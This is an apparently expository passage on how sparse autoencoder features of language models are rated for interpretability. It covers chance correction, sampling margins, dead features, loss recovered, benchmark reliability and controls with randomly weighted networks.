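The chance level differs from test to test, so the raw percentages can't go side by side. A simple correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random. If *p* is the share of right answers and *c* the chance level, the share that people knew is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*):

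| Study | Task | Chance | Right answers | Known, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | One intruder among five snippets | 20% | 65% | 56% |
| *SAEExplainer* | One of two texts | 50% | 87% | 75% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | Yes or no for one passage (pooled answers) | 50% | 90% | 80% |

The order mostly follows how the researchers chose the examples. Paulo and Belrose included weak activations, while the annotators for *SAEExplainer* saw only strong ones, and the clinicians saw only clear cases from top-scoring features.

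The choice of non-activating examples matters just as much. Paulo and Belrose took their intruders from snippets that activate other features, and these are usually about something else. If a feature fires on river names in flood reports, a rater will find the intruder whether they think the feature is about rivers, floods or natural disasters. The "coff" feature would probably pass too, because an intruder would hardly ever be about coffee or contain the word "coffin". To find the limits of a concept, researchers need near misses, such as a text about a cruise on the Danube. *SAEExplainer* came closer to this by using non-activating texts with similar meanings, but it is hard to think of the right near miss without already suspecting what is wrong with the label.

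As with ratings from a dashboard, a low score can also come from gaps in the rater's knowledge.

None of the human tests measures how a feature affects the model's output. A feature that fires only on the word "span" in a network with shuffled weights would pass all of them. *SAEExplainer* includes an automated test of a feature's effect on output. The model writes text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified, and a language model picks which of the three sets of text fits the explanation. Guessing would score 33%, and explanations from the paper's method scored 76% on one set of features. People could do the same task, reading generated text instead of a dashboard. They would then be judging the feature by its effects, so a label that described only its inputs would often fail.

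## From rated features to claims about a dictionary

Researchers rate features one at a time but usually make claims about a whole dictionary. The table lists four common claims of this kind, from weakest to strongest. Each needs something that the ratings don't contain.

| Claim | What it needs besides the ratings |
|---|---|
| The sampled features look interpretable | A random sample and a stated bar for passing |
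| Most of the dictionary is interpretable | A margin for sampling error, and a count of the features that no one could have rated |
| This dictionary is better than that one | A matched comparison, and a purpose to be better for |
| The features describe what the model computes | Experiments on the network, and a comparison with a network that has learned nothing |

### Thirty features from each dictionary

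*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports margins of error for its ratings, so readers can judge how far the ratings generalize. The researchers trained 14 SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, one for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and one for each of two other models. Two of them worked together to rate 30 random live features from each SAE, where "live" meant that the feature fired at least once in 100,000 inputs. Their standard was strict, requiring a clear pattern in both strong and weak examples.

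Between 60% and 97% of the features passed, depending on the SAE, and the average for GPT-2 Small was 80%. This shows that most of the sampled features looked interpretable to two people who were also authors of the paper.

A claim about the whole dictionary needs a margin for the luck of the draw. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, 24 of the 30 features passed, out of a dictionary of 49,152. If the true share of interpretable features is *p*, samples of 30 will vary around it with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30). The 95% interval contains every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 80%:

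$$|0.80 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}$$

This holds for values of *p* from about 63% to 90%. The researchers used a slightly more cautious method and got 61% to 92%. The size of the dictionary hardly affects the range, because a random sample of 30 features gives about the same precision for a dictionary of 34 million features as for one of 49,152. Only rating more features narrows it. Getting within 5 points of an 80% share would take about 250 features, or four to eight hours at one to two minutes each.

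These intervals weaken some of the paper's summaries. The researchers write that most live features were interpretable in every SAE, and that the share was often above 80%. However, the interval extends below 50% in three of the 14 SAEs and lies entirely above 80% in only three. The average across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small is much more precise, since 288 of 360 features passed, giving an interval of about 76% to 84%. The differences between layers are unlikely to be due to chance, because 12 equally interpretable layers would produce a spread this wide only about once in 1,000 tries.

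None of this accounts for mistakes by the raters. Suppose they rate 80% of features as interpretable. If they accept every interpretable feature and also 30% of the others, the true share is 71%. If they instead miss one interpretable feature in ten and accept none of the others, the true share is 89%. The researchers expect that the raters made both kinds of mistake, and a larger sample would not reduce either.

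### Features that never reach a rater

The 80% is a share of live features. Dead features have no activating examples to put on their pages, and the researchers left them out of the denominator. Their results table does not give the number they removed from each dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 features, 11% of their dictionary, as dead or of "ultralow density" (almost never firing). If 80% (an invented figure) of the remaining 3,636 features were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the share for the whole dictionary would be 71%. Even if all the remaining features were interpretable, the share would be only 89%. The assumption about the excluded features is close to the researchers' own impression that almost none of the ultralow-density features made sense.

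They suspect that these features are an artefact of SAE training and reflect nothing in the language model. That is a good reason to leave them out of a claim about the model, but not out of a claim about the dictionary, which someone may want to search or use as a whole.

The gap can be much larger than 11%. Bricken and colleagues' paper summarizes an outside replication in which more than half of the features formed an ultra-low-frequency cluster. Nearly all the features in that cluster had the same encoder weights, so the SAE had in effect learned one direction thousands of times. In a dictionary like that, "80% of live features" would be less than 40% of all features.

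The density cut-off is also partly a choice. Bricken and colleagues found that in runs with many features and a strong sparsity penalty, the ultralow-density cluster overlaps with the ordinary one. Their threshold was one firing in a million examples and the attention study's was one in 100,000 inputs, so a percentage from one study would change under the other's threshold.

### Counting features or counting firings

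The rating studies described so far count every feature once, whether it fires on one token in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Here is an invented dictionary in which that matters:

| | Features | Each fires on | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features | 900 | 1 token in 100,000 | 90% |
| Common features | 100 | 1 token in 1,000 | 40% |

85% of the features in the dictionary are interpretable. But the common features are interpretable less often and account for 92% of all firings, so only 44% of firings come from an interpretable feature.

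The 85% would suit someone who plans to pick features from the list, but someone who wants to see which features are active on a piece of text would need the 44%, because most of what they see will come from the common features. A random sample of 30 features would include only about three common ones, which is too few to estimate the 44%. The simplest remedy is to sample features in proportion to how often they fire, so that the plain average of their ratings estimates the share of firings that a person can interpret.

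Real dictionaries can be just as lopsided. In the JumpReLU study, a dictionary of 131,000 features could have up to 79 that fire on more than 10% of tokens. If each fired on exactly 10%, there would be about eight of them active per token on average. The sparsest SAEs in that study averaged about 20 active features per token. A few dozen features that a random sample will almost certainly miss could therefore make up a large share of the features active on a token.

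### The part of the activations that no one rates

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly. The reconstruction error belongs to no feature, so it has no activating examples or dashboard for raters to judge. Even if every feature in a dictionary passed, part of the layer would remain unexplained.

Researchers estimate the size of this part by replacing the layer's real activations with the SAE's output and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They compare that with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

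$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}}$$

Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. The SAEs in the attention study recovered between 75% and 99%.

The percentage depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. If a model's normal loss is 3.00, and it rises to 3.21 with the SAE and to 4.00 with zeros, the loss recovered is 79%. If the loss with zeros were 10.00 instead, the same SAE would score 97%. The attention researchers warn that this makes it hard to compare SAEs at different sites, because deleting the residual stream raises the loss far more than deleting one attention layer. They recommend reporting the raw losses as well.

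Multiplying 80% interpretable by 79% recovered also doesn't show that people understand 63% of the layer, because the interpretable features may account for more or less than 80% of the recovered performance. Bricken and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by having a language model predict every feature's activations from its written explanation, then running the network on those predictions and measuring how much performance remains. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features this way on a single 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

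### Better for what?

A small lead in ratings is hard to establish, as the power calculations for the gated SAEs showed. Even a clear lead doesn't show what the higher-rated dictionary is better for. People may want features they can read, features that detect a concept in text, or features that change what the model writes, and a different dictionary may be best for each. For example, *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries, rebuilt activations slightly less well than other designs but were far better at keeping different concepts in different features.

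If interpretability scores predicted performance on such tasks, researchers could rate features and skip the other tests. The recent evidence concerns scores from language models rather than people. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score, then tested how well its features could steer the model. To steer with a feature, they added its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Another language model judged whether the text expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

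The interpretability and steering scores agreed only loosely. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.30, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The link was stronger among sparse SAEs. Tau was 0.54 with about 50 features active per token, but from about 160 upwards it was too small to distinguish from zero. Raters usually see sparse SAEs, so the overall tau may understate the link for the SAEs they rate. However, each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, spread over three language models, and a language model whose SAEs happened to do well on both scores would raise tau by itself.

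Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved a great deal, and the link with interpretability disappeared. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. That conclusion may be too strong because, according to their outline of the method, they compared interpretability with each SAE's gain from the selection. An SAE that already steered well has less room to gain, and that alone could hide a link between interpretability and steering.

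Researchers usually test how well features detect concepts with sparse probing. They train a simple classifier on a handful of features and test whether it can recognise, for example, the language of a text. Later researchers cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) for the finding that methods trained directly on labelled examples often beat SAEs at this. Someone who already knows which concept to look for may therefore have little use for a dictionary, however readable it is.

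*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks whether the tests in SAEBench can tell good SAEs from bad ones. Two of them, which measure what happens when researchers delete the features tied to a concept, gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained, when they counted the 500 most relevant features. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that follows Kantamneni and colleagues and uses 113 datasets instead of five. But when Chanin trained four close variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures could confidently tell them apart, and the automated interpretability score was not among the seven. The measures also ranked those four variants almost independently of each other (an average correlation of 0.08, against 0.44 for four very different SAEs), so when dictionaries are similar, doing best on one measure is almost no evidence of doing well on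 the others.

Noise in the interpretability scores is a further problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features after changing one part of the automated procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations, or the wording of an explanation. For one common score on a small model, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the SAE architecture for less than 7%. The highest-ranked features often changed from one draw to the next.

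This affects some comparisons more than others. Noise from the draw mostly averages out over the roughly 250 features in each test, so a comparison of two dictionaries within one study can still hold. Changing the text collection moves the scores of many features together. It shifted the average of the same score from 0.57 to 0.71, which is more than most differences between architectures, so averages from papers that used different text are not comparable. A person with a dashboard also sees one draw from one collection, so human ratings of single features probably vary for the same reason, but van der Ben and colleagues tested only language models.

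### Labelling the data instead of the features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use human judgement at a different point. People label the concepts in a set of images, and a program looks for features that fire on the images with each label. The program can match one concept to several features, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies.

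A feature could match a label by accident, for instance by responding to a background that striped birds tend to have. To rule this out, the researchers made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The matched features should be active only in the image that has the attribute.

Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed images. They match better partly because they offer more candidates for every label. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, and they recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

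The matching score is an average over the labelled concepts, so it measures how well the dictionary covers them. Ratings of random features measure how many of the features correspond to a concept. A dictionary with perfect matches for 100 labels and 10,000 other features that nobody can interpret would get a perfect matching score but do badly in a rating study. It would suit someone who cares about those 100 concepts but would be useless for discovering concepts that no one has thought to label.

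### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a dictionary that helps to explain a network. People must be able to interpret when each feature fires. They must also be able to interpret its effects on later layers, and those effects must agree with when it fires. Finally, the features must account for much of what the layer does. Ratings mostly address the first condition.

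A pattern in a feature's firing can come from the text alone, as their shuffled network showed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a much larger version of that control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on copies with random weights, then had a language model explain and score 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. A control that gave every token fresh random noise as input scored close to chance, so the procedure can give a dictionary low scores when there is nothing to find. But features from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens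 in later layers.

Few studies have tested human ratings this way. In Bricken and colleagues' control, the paper's own authors judged the features, and the network had a single layer. No one appears to have shown several blinded raters a mix of features from trained and randomised versions of a larger language model. Raters would probably accept many of the randomised model's features as interpretable unless the page also showed logit effects.

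The experiment could be small. If raters accepted 80% of features from the trained network and 65% from the random one, about 135 features from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Only 15 points of the 80% would then be evidence of anything the network had learned.

Researchers can randomise the SAE as well as the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained with some parts, such as the encoder or the decoder, frozen at random values. These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones on all four kinds of evaluation, including automated interpretability. The researchers conclude that passing standard benchmarks may be necessary but is not enough to show that an SAE has found a meaningful decomposition. In vision, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that neurons and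 clusters of activity already differed in interpretability before the network was trained. Training mainly changed what the units responded to, from simple properties such as colour to the kind of object in the image.

### Does the model use the features?

Similar features recur in separately trained models, which is one reason to think that features belong to the model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest counterpart in the new model's dictionary. The median correlation between the paired features' activations was 0.72, against 0.46 for the same comparison between neurons. But both models learned from the same text, so this comparison can't fully separate what comes from the model from what comes from the data.

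A more direct test is to delete features and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement, one of the two tasks in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred the correct verb ("does" rather than "do", for example), and looked for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that accounted for the preference. A good circuit passes two checks:

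- **Faithfulness:** with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, the preference should stay close to its normal level. The ideal score is 1.
- **Completeness:** with the circuit itself fixed at its average activation, the preference should vanish. The ideal score is 0.

Suppose the preference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every unit fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the completeness score is 0.05.

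Earlier studies had found that circuits of SAE features were much smaller than circuits of neurons, which seemed to show that features are closer to the model's real working parts. Arora and colleagues argue that those studies should have used the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP's outputs, which mix the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues made this change and used a better method of estimating each unit's influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both checks, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of SAE features. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error, which can appear in a circuit of SAE features as a component that no one can interpret.

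The result shows that ratings can't determine which units the model uses. Human raters scored features far above neurons in every comparison described here, yet on this task the neurons explained the model's behaviour just as compactly. The result covers one grammatical behaviour in templated sentences and a case study of questions about cities and states, so it doesn't show that neurons are the better units everywhere.

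### Why rate features at all

Much of this evidence counts against relying on ratings alone, but it also makes ratings harder to drop. If classifiers trained on labelled examples detect known concepts better than a dictionary does, and neurons give circuits that are just as small, a dictionary's main remaining advantage is that people can read it and find things they weren't looking for. A dictionary that people cannot read lacks that advantage, whatever its benchmark scores.

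Ratings can also quickly show that a dictionary is bad. If only 3 of 30 randomly chosen features pass, the 95% confidence interval for the dictionary's pass rate is about 3% to 26%, so an hour of work is enough to reject the claim that most of its features are interpretable. A high pass rate is weaker evidence that a dictionary is good, because features from a random network might pass too.

Automated scores can't replace human ratings, because they need checking themselves. Chanin tested several benchmarks on artificial data with 16,384 known features, which makes it possible to calculate how many an SAE has recovered. At some settings, one benchmark's score fell as the SAEs improved. This method can't check interpretability scores, whether automated or human, because the artificial features have no text to explain or read. On real text, the most direct way to find out whether people understand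 a feature is still to ask them, preferably by having them predict where it fires.

A feature can be real and still be hard to describe simply. A low rating is therefore a reason to drop the claim that people can understand the feature, but not to leave the feature out of an account of what the model does. Similarly, a neuron with a low rating may still help the model choose "does" over "do".
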